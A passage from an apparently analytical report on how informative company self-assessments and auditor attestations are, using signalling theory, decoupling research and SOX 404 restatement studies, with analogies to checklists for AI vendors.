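Liability may, however, lead companies to make vague statements or avoid testing their products. A vendor that has never tested its chatbot on children's doses cannot knowingly misstate the result. Kartik extends the model to senders who can be vague or stay silent without penalty. In the extreme case where lying is impossible, the vendor with the best score publishes it, the next best publishes so that customers do not assume its score is worse, and so on, so silence reveals a poor score. This process, called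 unravelling, breaks down when a silent vendor may have no score. A truthful "Yes" to AI Verify's item on benchmarks and red-teaming rules out that explanation, because it means that the results are on file. A customer who asks for them and is refused has some reason to think they are poor, although the vendor may also be protecting trade secrets.

### Costly reports as signals

Effort can make a report believable even without penalties. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). *Signaling to Experts* describes the standard version, in which education is purely wasteful but harder for less productive workers, so employers can infer productivity from it. The difference in difficulty is essential, because effort that is equally hard and equally rewarding for careful and careless firms would not distinguish them.

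Suppose a careful vendor already has logs and test results and can complete a toolkit in two weeks. A careless vendor would need twenty weeks to produce them, and either vendor would do at most ten weeks of work to win the contract. Only the careful vendor completes the toolkit, so customers can infer care from the finished form. But if nobody asks to see the evidence, the careless vendor can tick "Yes" on every item in an afternoon. Even if somebody asks, a language model can draft a plausible oversight policy in minutes. Logs and test results that an outsider can rerun are harder to fake, so any evidence of care comes mostly from the items that require them.

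Website seals show how a signal meant to identify trustworthy sites can end up marking less trustworthy ones. TRUSTe certified websites that met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman compared certified sites with others, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. The sample contained more than 500,000 leading websites, according to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. By SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4 per cent of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, blames lax verification for letting untrustworthy sites obtain the seal.

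TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both sides could be right if sites with a poor reputation gain most from a seal, because applicants may then start out worse than average, improve, and still end up worse than average. In that case, certification would have helped somewhat by finding gaps, but it would have misled anyone who took the seal as a sign of a better-than-average site. TRUSTe's standards were also about privacy, so a site could honestly meet them and still be unsafe in other ways.

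### Paperwork that stays apart from the work

The economic theories treat the company as one person who knows the truth and decides what to say. Sociologists offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to lie. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt formal structures largely because funders, regulators and the public expect them. These expectations matter most where outsiders find it hard to judge the output. The expected rules are general, sometimes contradict each other and often fit the job badly, so enforcing them strictly would mainly expose these problems. The organisation therefore keeps the structure on paper and lets its staff use their own judgement, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

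Meyer and Rowan also predict that such organisations will avoid inspection and that outsiders will go along with this. Hospitals, they write, try to ignore data on cure rates, and accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value. They contrast carmakers with schools, because a customer can inspect a car but it is much harder to show that a school leaver is defective. A chatbot is somewhere between the two. They also describe American schools moving from training judged by strict criteria to vaguer services judged by certification. Good tests of behaviour could move AI the other way, from certification towards strict criteria.

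Work can still be good when decoupling occurs. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence decoupling creates is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who feel trusted often make things work informally. The hospital's pharmacist might skip the official review but still ring the developers about every odd answer, so the log would show less care than the pharmacist took.

Organisations also decouple policy from practice for different reasons. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals and finds that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. *Do policymakers mean what they say* (Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen, 2024) argues that policymakers often promote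 such practices as a ritual, without expecting organisations to take them very seriously.

### Steps that people carry out to no effect

An organisation can also do everything on its form and still miss the goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and argue that it has become more common and more serious than the gap between policy and practice. Demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies say, even when nobody knows whether the policies work. Bromley and Powell expect this to lead to more complex internal structures, constant reform, and resources diverted from the main goal.

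In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a paper on voluntary sustainability standards, Wijen (2014) says the gap between following practices and achieving their goals is most common where practices, causes and performance are all hard to understand and chart. Large language models fit this description well. An attestation would not reveal the gap, because the answers on the form are right. The natural reply to Bromley and Powell is that some steps, such as testing before release, plausibly do help, and that it may be possible to find out which. Kim and colleagues start from this premise.

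### Rituals and targets

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors cannot inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its system of control, and organisations then build systems that are easy to inspect. In Mökander's summary, Power calls the financial audit a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort.

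The ritual also affects which risks get onto the list. According to a case study of his research for REF, the British assessment of university research, Power thought that firms before the financial crisis looked at themselves in isolation and overlooked the risks that came from their connections with one another. He also thought they gave more attention to risks that were easy to audit than to difficult ones. A toolkit written the same way would have many items about documents and few about what happens when thousands of patients rely on the same model.

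Power's critics can reply that comfort is justified when the control is sound, and that checking a control takes less effort than redoing the work. Mökander draws a fairly hopeful lesson from Power, that regular and transparent audits of AI could build trust between parties with competing interests.

Behaviour tests have a related weakness: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It applies when raising the score is easier than improving what it measures. For example, if a developer trains a chatbot on the published questions of a medical benchmark, its score will rise more than the quality of its advice. The law has exceptions, because secret or changing questions make this harder and some measures are difficult to raise without real improvement.

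### Evidence that would count against each theory

A fully ticked checklist is compatible with all of these theories, so distinguishing between them requires evidence from outside the checklist. Several could be true at once. For example, a checklist might help the team that fills it in but give a customer no information.

| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Filling in the form exposes gaps | Teams that get a checklist at random find and fix no more faults than other teams |
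| Unchecked claims are cheap talk | Vendors with something to sell often admit real faults, though nobody checks or punishes them |
| Penalties make statements honest | Companies admit no more failings where detection is likelier and punishment heavier |
| Costly reports separate careful from careless firms | Firms that complete the report fail as often as similar firms that do not |
| Paperwork stays apart from daily work | Surprise inspections find staff doing what the documents describe |
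| Steps do not serve their goal | Organisations that verifiably carry out the steps have fewer failures than similar ones that do not |
| Auditing controls is a ritual | Companies whose auditors test their controls publish fewer wrong accounts than similar companies |
| Targets spoil measures | Scores predict failures as well after buyers start to demand them as before |

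## Natural experiments: does an outside attestation reduce restatements?

If auditing controls is mostly a ritual, as Michael Power's theory suggests, companies with an attestation should publish wrong accounts about as often as similar companies without one. The Sarbanes-Oxley exemptions let researchers check this, because they depend on things such as share value that have little to do with how careful a company is. Economists call this a natural experiment, because a rule divided the companies in a way that researchers can sometimes treat as nearly random.

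### Restatement rates with and without attestation

In its 2013 report, GAO counted 6,436 restatements by 4,536 companies from 2005 to 2011. On average, exempt companies made up 60 per cent of all public companies and almost 64 per cent of those that restated, so their restatement rate was a little under a fifth higher than that of other companies. For example, if 100 of 1,000 companies restated in a year, they would include about 64 of the 600 exempt companies (10.7 per cent) and about 36 of the 400 others (9 per cent). The exempt companies' rate was higher in every year except 2005.

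The two groups made similar mistakes, most often in ongoing operating expenses. Exempt companies' restatements were somewhat more likely to make the accounts look worse (88 per cent against 81 per cent). In 2011 they were also less likely to be "revision restatements", a milder kind after which investors can generally still rely on the old accounts. But errors lasted longer at companies with attestation, nine quarters on average against almost six.

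GAO's yearly figures separate the exempt companies that volunteered for an attestation from the rest:

| Year | Exempt, no attestation | Share restating | Exempt, volunteered | Share restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,253 | 10.3% | 80 | 8.8% |
| 2006 | 5,755 | 13.0% | 103 | 11.7% |
| 2007 | 5,370 | 9.6% | 160 | 7.5% |
| 2008 | 5,659 | 7.4% | 256 | 6.6% |
| 2009 | 5,850 | 6.6% | 435 | 5.5% |
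| 2010 | 5,816 | 7.8% | 350 | 4.6% |
| 2011 | 5,160 | 7.6% | 299 | 7.7% |

On average, 7.5 per cent of volunteers restated each year, against 8.9 per cent of the other exempt companies. The yearly figures fluctuate because there are few volunteers. Over the seven years, 111 volunteers restated. About 135 would have done so if they had matched the other companies' rate in each year. That difference is probably too big to be chance alone, but not by much.

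GAO describes a 2009 study by the data company Audit Analytics that comes closest to the position of someone reading a completed self-assessment, because it looked only at companies that had declared their controls effective. Those without an outside attestation had a restatement rate 46 per cent higher than those with one. For example, if 50 in every 1,000 companies with an attestation later restated, 73 in every 1,000 without one would have. By this measure, a clean report is less reliable when only management has signed it, though most companies with such a report still did not restate.

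Later figures are less clear. The SEC calculated how many companies issued material restatements, meaning corrections large enough to matter to investors, for accounts from 2014 to 2016. GAO reproduced the results in 2025:

| Type of company | Attestation | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filer | Exempt | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Accelerated filer | Required | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
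| Large accelerated filer | Required | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth company | Exempt | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The first two rows leave out emerging growth companies. Small exempt companies restated slightly less often than the medium-sized companies that needed an attestation.

GAO also drew a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, 56 by exempt companies and 44 by others. In 93 of them, management said that controls had been ineffective. Among the exempt companies, 41 (73 per cent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, against 26 (59 per cent) of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance in so small a sample, and GAO warns against generalising from it. Every company in the sample had restated, so the sample cannot show whether attestation makes restating less likely. The admissions also came with the correction, when it would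 have been hard to maintain that the controls had worked, so they do not show whether companies had admitted to weaknesses before the error came out.

### Reasons the groups would differ anyway

Much of the difference in restatement rates between companies in the SEC's figures has nothing to do with attestation. Accelerated and large accelerated filers both need an attestation, yet accelerated filers, which are smaller, restated nearly twice as often. Non-accelerated filers and emerging growth companies are both exempt, yet emerging growth companies, which are generally younger, restated 1.6 times as often. Both gaps are wider than the one between non-accelerated and accelerated filers, which do differ in attestation. Size and age could help explain the two wider gaps, since a small company may have one bookkeeper who both records and approves payments, and a young one may still be installing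 its accounting software.

A change in the mix of companies can also outweigh any effect of attestation, which makes the 2021 figure badly misleading as evidence about attestation. That year, exempt companies made up 49 per cent of companies but accounted for 77 per cent of all restatements. According to GAO, the main cause was a boom in special purpose acquisition companies, which have no business of their own and exist to raise money and buy another firm. Many of them restated twice over technical questions about accounting for their warrants and redeemable shares. By 2023, exempt companies' share of restatements had fallen to 62 per cent.

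Volunteers are a problem for a different reason: a company that pays for an attestation it doesn't need probably expects to pass. GAO cites a study that found volunteers tend to have better controls in the first place. The number of volunteers rose 70 per cent from 2008 to 2009, when small companies still expected the requirement to apply to them, so others were apparently preparing for it. Companies that prepare early are probably well organised, too.

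Undetected errors are the hardest problem. SEC officials told GAO that exempt and non-exempt companies might differ in how likely their errors are to be detected and how long detection takes. Suppose that without attestation, 200 companies in 1,000 publish a material error and half of these errors are later found, so 100 companies restate. With attestation, only 140 publish an error, but the auditor's extra testing raises the share found to 70 per cent, so 98 restate. Attestation would then have prevented 30 per cent of the errors while barely changing the restatement rate.

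### Comparing companies on either side of $75 million

To deal with size and age, researchers can compare companies that are nearly the same size but fall on different sides of the legal line. This is called a regression discontinuity design. For Section 404(b) it works as follows:

1. Take only companies whose public float is near $75 million, for example between $25 million and $125 million.
2. Plot the outcome, such as the share of companies that restate, against public float. It will probably slope, because bigger companies differ from smaller ones.
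3. Fit one line to the companies below $75 million and another to those above, and measure the jump between the two lines at exactly $75 million. Size cannot explain a jump, because a company worth $74 million is hardly smaller than one worth $76 million.
4. Measure the jump at the same point in the share of companies that have an attestation.
5. Divide the first jump by the second.

The last two steps make the design "fuzzy". They are necessary because the line does not fully determine which companies have an attestation. Some companies below it volunteer, and others still need one because a company that has crossed $75 million stays in the higher category until its float falls well below that. The SEC raised this exit point from $50 million to $60 million in *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (Federal Register, 2020). Suppose 10 per cent of companies just below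 the line have an attestation and 80 per cent of those just above it do, a jump of 70 percentage points. If the restatement rate falls from 9.0 to 7.6 per cent at the line, the estimated effect of attestation is 1.4 divided by 0.7, a reduction of 2 percentage points.

McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Have the Effects of SOX Section 404(b) Compliance Changed Over Time?* to study companies with a float of $25 million to $125 million from 2004 to 2015. They summarised an earlier draft on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies that had to comply with the attestation requirement had 50 per cent higher audit fees and 25 per cent higher overheads (selling, general and administrative expenses, which include most of the staff time spent on controls).

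Regulators had expected these costs to fall from the second year as companies and auditors gained experience. They didn't fall until 2009 and 2010, when the difference in audit fees shrank and the difference in overheads was no longer statistically significant. In 2011, both differences returned to about their early level. McCallen and colleagues link the increase to PCAOB inspectors, who had begun to look more closely at how auditors tested controls. The work that goes into an attestation therefore seems to depend partly on whether somebody is checking the auditor.

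The study found no sign that the extra work made accounts more reliable. It did not detect fewer restatements or smaller "abnormal accruals" at companies with an attestation. Accruals are entries that record income or costs before any cash moves, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers predict a normal level from facts such as a company's sales and treat any difference from it as a possible sign that managers have adjusted the figures. This measure is rough because an unusual year can produce unusual accruals even when managers report honestly.

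McCallen and colleagues also found that, once companies below the threshold had to report control deficiencies too, companies with an attestation were slightly less likely to report them. One explanation is that auditors get their clients to fix the worst problems before the year ends, leaving less to report. But the researchers point out that this should also have improved the accounts, and they found no evidence that it did.

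The design assumes that companies don't choose which side of the threshold to be on, but some do. In its May 2026 proposal to widen the exemption, the SEC reviewed studies of "bunching", an unusual number of companies just below a threshold. One found bunching at the $75 million threshold mostly from 2003 to 2009 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. Another found that companies stayed below such thresholds mainly by borrowing money instead of selling shares. If these companies had unusually poor controls, the comparison would make attestation look more effective than it is, so this bias would not explain the finding of no benefit. But if they were well-run companies that saw no need for the expense, the comparison would make attestation look less effective than it is.

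Restatements are also rare, so a modest benefit is easy to miss. Even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 2,500 company-years in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 6 per cent. A threshold design needs more because it also has to estimate the slopes. The lack of evidence for a benefit therefore doesn't show that there is none, although a very large effect would probably have shown up over twelve years.

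### When one auditor does both jobs

*Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2019) compared small companies near the attestation threshold from 2007 to 2013. The attested companies, whose auditors examined both the accounts and the controls, were more likely to have material misstatements in their accounts than companies whose auditors examined only the accounts. They also had larger abnormal accruals.

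The audit standard suggests a way that more auditing could lead to worse accounts. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who has good evidence that a control works can ordinarily do less direct checking of the figures it protects. Suppose an auditor tests the control over supplier invoices, concludes that it works, and then checks 20 invoices instead of 60. This is sensible if the control works, but if the auditor tested it badly and missed a fault, the company has a faulty control and fewer checks on its invoices.

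Auditors sometimes test controls badly. Schroeder and Shepardson (2016), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?*, cite a 2013 PCAOB disclosure that 15 per cent of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective. The PCAOB picks many of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the share among all audits may be lower. Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence that poor control audits harmed the audit of the accounts, and that auditors had trouble combining the two audits where the work called for judgement.

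Although all the companies are small, the comparison is still between larger and smaller ones, and those with combined audits may have had more complicated accounts. This is not enough to conclude that attestation usually makes accounts worse. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for any form of assurance in which assessors test the output less because they view the process favourably.

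### When the SEC removed the requirement

In 2020 the SEC added a revenue test, and most companies with revenue under $100 million no longer needed the attestations they had been getting. This gave researchers a different kind of natural experiment, and McCallen and colleagues rewrote their working paper around it. The 2024 version, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement*, uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

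Suppose that after 2020 the share of companies with misstated accounts rose from 5 to 6 per cent among those just under $100 million in revenue, and from 4 to 5 per cent among those just over. Both shares rose by one point, so the exemption probably made no difference. Comparing the groups only after the change, or looking only at the newly exempt group over time, would make the exemption look harmful. The design assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new rule.

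McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the newly exempt companies had more material weaknesses, more misstatements or larger abnormal accruals than companies just over the line. Few of the newly exempt companies kept buying an attestation. The researchers infer that most did not think it worth the money, which fits the SEC's estimate that fewer than 6 per cent of all exempt companies obtained one voluntarily in 2024. But managers may undervalue attestations because, as the SEC notes, some of the benefit, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole, goes to people outside the company.

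This is the cleanest comparison of attestation with self-assessment alone, because both groups assessed their own controls before and after the change, and the exemption removed only the auditor's attestation. But the newly exempt companies had built their controls under an auditor's scrutiny, and those controls would not have weakened at once. A company that had never faced an attestation might be worse off. Errors also take years to surface, so a study completed in 2024 may have missed some. The finding on material weaknesses is the least reassuring of the three, because after the exemption the main source of information about a company's weaknesses is the company itself. If controls got worse and management stopped noticing, the number of reported weaknesses would stay the same or even fall.

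### Studies that find a benefit

Other research does find that attestation improves accounts. *The Benefits of Auditors' Attestation on Internal Control*, a paper presented at an American Accounting Association regional meeting, found that Section 404(b) significantly reduced the probability that a company would later restate its annual report and made auditors more likely to detect and correct misstatements. It also found that differences between the two groups of companies before the requirement began could not explain these results. Better detection helps explain why restatements fell, because an error corrected before publication does not require a restatement later.

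Holder, Karim and Robin (2013) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* They compared how the quality of accounts changed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in companies that needed an attestation and companies that did not. Quality deteriorated significantly among the exempt companies but not among the others, even when they compared the exempt companies only with smaller companies that had an attestation. However, they measured quality mainly by accruals, which can show signs that managers adjusted the figures but do not prove errors.

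In 2011, SEC staff studied companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million. According to the trade magazine The Accountant, the staff concluded that financial reporting is more reliable when an auditor is involved in assessing controls, and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection. Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years*, a broad literature review, was more cautious. It found that financial reporting quality seemed to have risen after the act, but that research on whether the act caused the rise was weak.

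### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they cover different years. Larger companies began both the self-assessment and the attestation in November 2004. Companies below $75 million did not have to assess their own controls under Section 404(a) until the end of 2007. Studies of the first three years therefore compare companies with both requirements to companies with neither, so any benefit could come from management's own assessment. Only later comparisons isolate the effect of the attestation.

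| Comparison | Did the companies without attestation assess themselves? | Result for companies with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, all companies, 2005–2011 | Only from the end of 2007 | Fewer restatements |
| Audit Analytics, clean reports, 2009 | Yes | Fewer restatements |
| Holder, Karim and Robin, before and after the act | Not at first | Better accruals |
| McCallen and colleagues, $75 million line, 2004–2015 | Only from the end of 2007 | No detectable difference |
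| Bhaskar and colleagues, small companies, 2007–2013 | In nearly all years | More misstatements |
| SEC, medium against small companies, 2014–2016 | Yes | Nearly the same rate of material restatements |
| McCallen and colleagues, 2020 exemption | Yes | No detectable difference |

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, since the Audit Analytics comparison covered only companies that had assessed themselves and still found a large gap. But that comparison did not adjust for company size or age. The two studies by McCallen and colleagues were the most careful to compare similar companies, and neither found a benefit. Most of the gap in the raw figures is therefore probably due to the kinds of companies that are exempt. This is uncertain because other studies did report a benefit after adjusting for earlier differences. It is especially uncertain for the early years, when many companies were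 having their controls examined for the first time and auditors had the most to find.

The auditing standard also changed in 2007, when the PCAOB replaced its original rules with a shorter standard that required auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to let a significant error through. The SEC adds that auditors now have to consider controls to some extent even when they examine only the accounts. It expects these changes to have reduced both the extra cost and benefit of an attestation, and it admits that they limit how far anyone can rely on the older studies.

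None of these comparisons measures the value of self-assessment itself. If companies restate equally often with and without an attestation, management's assessments may be so good that an auditor has nothing to add, or the assessments and the attestations may both be of little use. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need similar companies that do not assess themselves at all, but almost every public company has had to assess itself since 2007. Restatements fell after small companies began assessing themselves, but this is weak evidence that self-assessment helped. In GAO's figures, the restatement rate of exempt companies without an attestation fell from 9.6 per cent in 2007 to 6.6 per cent in 2009. The rate also fell among larger companies, which had been assessing themselves since 2004, and some observers attributed the decline to the SEC relaxing its view of which errors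 required a restatement.

The evidence is also mostly about small companies. A threshold design at $75 million estimates the effect on companies worth about $75 million, and the 2020 exemption covered companies with very little revenue. The SEC's 2026 proposal would raise the main line to a float of $2 billion and exempt companies of any size for their first five years of reporting. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would no longer need an attestation, about 60 per cent of those that need one now. Georgiev points out that they would include GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment with about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion. Its accounts are far more complicated than those of any company in the threshold studies, so an auditor might find more to correct, but its finance department is also far better staffed. If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers will be able to repeat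 the threshold comparison at $2 billion.

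## How often control reports gave warning

To estimate how many failings control reports catch, researchers look back at the reports of companies that later restated their accounts. Comparing companies with and without an attestation does not show this. In the main studies of this kind, about a third or fewer of the restating companies had disclosed a material weakness.

### What the reports had said

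Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts. Because even good controls let some errors through, they kept only the companies whose errors they could link to a control weakness that existed at the time. Only 32.4 per cent of these companies reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong. Most of the companies and their auditors said that the controls were effective, so the low rate is not just a failing of unaided self-assessment. The share that gave warning also fell over time, and Rice and Weber conclude that the recent drop in reported weaknesses may not mean that controls had improved.

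The detection rate depends on how researchers decide whether a weakness existed. A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to a press release from its publisher, the American Accounting Association (*Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*), 134 had reported a material weakness before the restatement. Of the 525 that had not, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak, and 211 did not. The share that gave warning was 30 per cent (134 of 448) among companies that admitted a weakness before or when they restated, but 20 per cent if all 659 had one.

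Radu and Segalin Zanella (2022), in *The effectiveness of the auditor’s opinion on the internal controls*, looked only at the auditor's opinion and found a similar figure. They compared 53 companies that restated their accounts with 53 that had clean accounts, between 2005 and 2018. All were large enough to need an attestation. At 34 per cent of the restating companies, the auditor had issued an adverse opinion, which means the controls were ineffective, during the misstated period or the year before. GAO adds that the other 66 per cent had a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. With only 53 restating companies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under a quarter to nearly a half. Adverse opinions were more common at the restating companies than at the others, so they carried some information.

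Warnings before fraud were about as rare. GAO cites a 2017 study by Donelson, Ege and McInnis of 127 frauds, of which 36 (28 per cent) came after an auditor had reported a material weakness. The study also found that a reported weakness predicted the discovery of fraud within three years. Such reports can predict fraud even though most frauds come without one, because the reports are uncommon. For example, if auditors reported a weakness at 8 per cent of all companies but at 28 per cent of those where a fraud later emerged, a company with a report would be about four and a half times as likely to have a fraud as one without.

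According to GAO, a 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements, although companies with material restatements were more likely to have ineffective controls. One possible reason is that many companies admit to a weakness only when they restate. Another is that most adverse reports repeat earlier ones. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a review of twenty years of filings, found that 76 per cent of the adverse management reports in 2025 were repeats.

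### Why a company might stay silent

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. The need for capital fits the theory of cheap talk, since these companies had an incentive to appear sound. The link with extra fees suggests that some auditors did not want to upset a lucrative client. Companies were more likely to give warning if they were in poor financial health, had reported problems before, had recently changed managers or auditors, or had an auditor who put in more work. New managers may find it easier to admit a weakness because they can blame their predecessors.

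*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found a similar pattern in the first year of reporting. It compared 56 companies that first reported their 2004 weaknesses in an amended report with 344 that disclosed them in their original report. The companies that amended tended to be larger, to use one of the four biggest audit firms, to pay that firm a larger share of its fees for non-audit work, and to have audit committees (the board members who oversee the audit) that met less often.

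The result for big audit firms may be partly due to the sample, as Rice and Weber acknowledge. If these firms prevent most of the errors that are easy to spot, the remaining restatements will involve weaknesses that are hard to spot.

Rice, Weber and Wu studied what happened to companies after they restated their accounts. Companies that had reported their control weaknesses beforehand fared worse than those that had not, even though the law required companies to report such weaknesses. The companies that had given warning were about 6 per cent more likely to face SEC action, 5 to 10 per cent more likely to face a class action lawsuit, 15 to 26 per cent more likely to lose a top manager and 6 to 9 per cent more likely to change auditor. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. The pattern held even where there was evidence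 that the misstatement was intentional.

Their explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. Consider a finance director who suspects that nobody checks the sales figures properly. If she investigates and reports a weakness, and the figures later prove wrong, her report is evidence against her. If she never investigates, she can plead ignorance, so she has a reason not to look. Hiding a weakness she has already found is riskier. Global Compliance News warns that the SEC would quite likely take action against individuals who knowingly withheld one.

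Companies that gave warning may have had worse controls in ways the researchers could not measure, which could explain the penalties. The study also covers only companies that restated. A company that reports a weakness and fixes it may avoid both the restatement and the penalties.

Auditors may have a similar reason to keep quiet. A study quoted by TheCorporateCounsel.net (2023) found that audit firms were significantly more likely to take a lead partner off a continuing client if that partner had issued an adverse control opinion to any client in the previous year.

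### What inspectors find in audits of controls

Auditors also miss weaknesses because they fail to identify the relevant controls to evaluate. *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka) used confidential PCAOB data to study why restatements so often come without warning, and found that this failure was a significant reason.

The PCAOB's reports on its 2025 inspections, published in August 2026, contain many examples. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a company that managed customers' assets using passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG tested no controls against the loss or misuse of those devices. At a lender, KPMG tested a control in which staff rechecked the risk ratings of loans, but did not consider that the staff had not finished that year's planned reviews.

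Auditors sometimes tested a review without evaluating what the reviewers did. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) describes an audit in which Ernst & Young (EY) tested a company's review of the budgets behind its estimate of customer sales incentives, but did not evaluate how staff judged whether those budgets were reasonable. A similar test could miss the problem when a hospital pharmacist scrolls through 100 answers in four minutes and signs the log.

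PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes PwC's first audit of an industrial company, in which PwC did not test any control over whether the company had classified its convertible debt correctly. The company later concluded that it had misclassified the debt, restated its accounts and added a material weakness to its control report. PwC then revised its opinion to match. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a poor control audit that also weakened the audit of the accounts. Deloitte relied on untested controls over prices and so checked too small a sample of one company's revenue.

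The inspectors found serious deficiencies in the control audit in 16 (7 per cent) of the 227 audits by these four firms that covered both accounts and controls. In nine of the 16, the auditor had not tested any control over an important risk. In seven, the auditor had tested a review without evaluating what the reviewers did. Some audits had both failings. The last three columns of the table come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). They give the share of all inspected audits with a serious deficiency, including deficiencies in the audit of the accounts.

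| Firm | Inspected audits that covered controls, 2025 | Deficient control audits, 2025 | All deficient audits, 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 57 | 2 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| EY | 59 | 3 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| KPMG | 56 | 7 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| PwC | 55 | 4 | 9% | 16% | 18% |

Two smaller firms did much worse in 2025, with deficiencies in 34 per cent of inspected audits at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton.

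A deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, but the opinion may still have been right. The PCAOB also mostly inspects riskier audits, and only parts of each. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms resulted in a restatement. This is only mildly reassuring, because the inspectors cannot examine a company's books and so can seldom tell whether the accounts are wrong. Inspections do sometimes expose a wrong opinion. After the 2023 inspections, EY changed its control opinion to adverse for two companies and PwC did so for one.

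The four firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025, and the reason is in dispute. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. It notes that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget, and suggests that inspections may have become more lenient. The post says this is speculation.

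### How much a clean report tells a reader

If reports detect only about a third of weaknesses, a clean report is weak evidence that controls are sound. Suppose that 20 per cent of companies have a serious weakness, that reports detect 32 per cent of these (Rice and Weber's rate, rounded), and that 3 per cent of sound companies wrongly report a weakness. About 15 per cent of companies with clean reports would then have a serious weakness, compared with 20 per cent of all companies. The 20 per cent and 3 per cent figures are assumptions.

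Of 1,000 companies, 200 then have a serious weakness; 64 of those companies report it and 136 do not. Of the 800 sound companies, 24 wrongly report a weakness and 776 give a clean report. That makes 912 clean reports, 136 of them from companies with a serious weakness. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious weakness only from 20 per cent to 14.9 per cent.

The general formula, where p is the share of companies with a weakness, d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound companies that wrongly report a weakness, is:

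Chance of a weakness after a clean report = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p at 20 per cent and f at 3 per cent, the result changes with the detection rate as follows:

| Detection rate | Chance of a weakness after a clean report | Chance of a weakness after a report of one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.1% | 62.5% |
| 32% | 14.9% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 11.4% | 80.6% |
| 70% | 7.2% | 85.4% |
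| 90% | 2.5% | 88.2% |

A clean report halves the chance of a weakness, from 20 to 10 per cent, only when the detection rate reaches about 57 per cent. A report that admits a weakness is much more informative, as the theory of lying costs predicts. Even at a detection rate of 32 per cent, it raises the chance to 73 per cent.

The assumption about false alarms hardly affects the value of a clean report. If 10 per cent of sound companies wrongly reported a weakness, the chance of a weakness after a clean report would be 15.9 per cent instead of 14.9. The share of companies with a weakness matters far more. If that share were 40 per cent, the chance after a clean report would still be 32 per cent.

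The assumptions imply that 8.8 per cent of companies report a weakness, which is roughly in line with actual reporting. KPMG (2025) found that 279 of 3,502 annual reports (8 per cent) disclosed one in the 2024 financial year. Other combinations of assumptions would fit this figure equally well.

### Weaknesses that companies fixed in time

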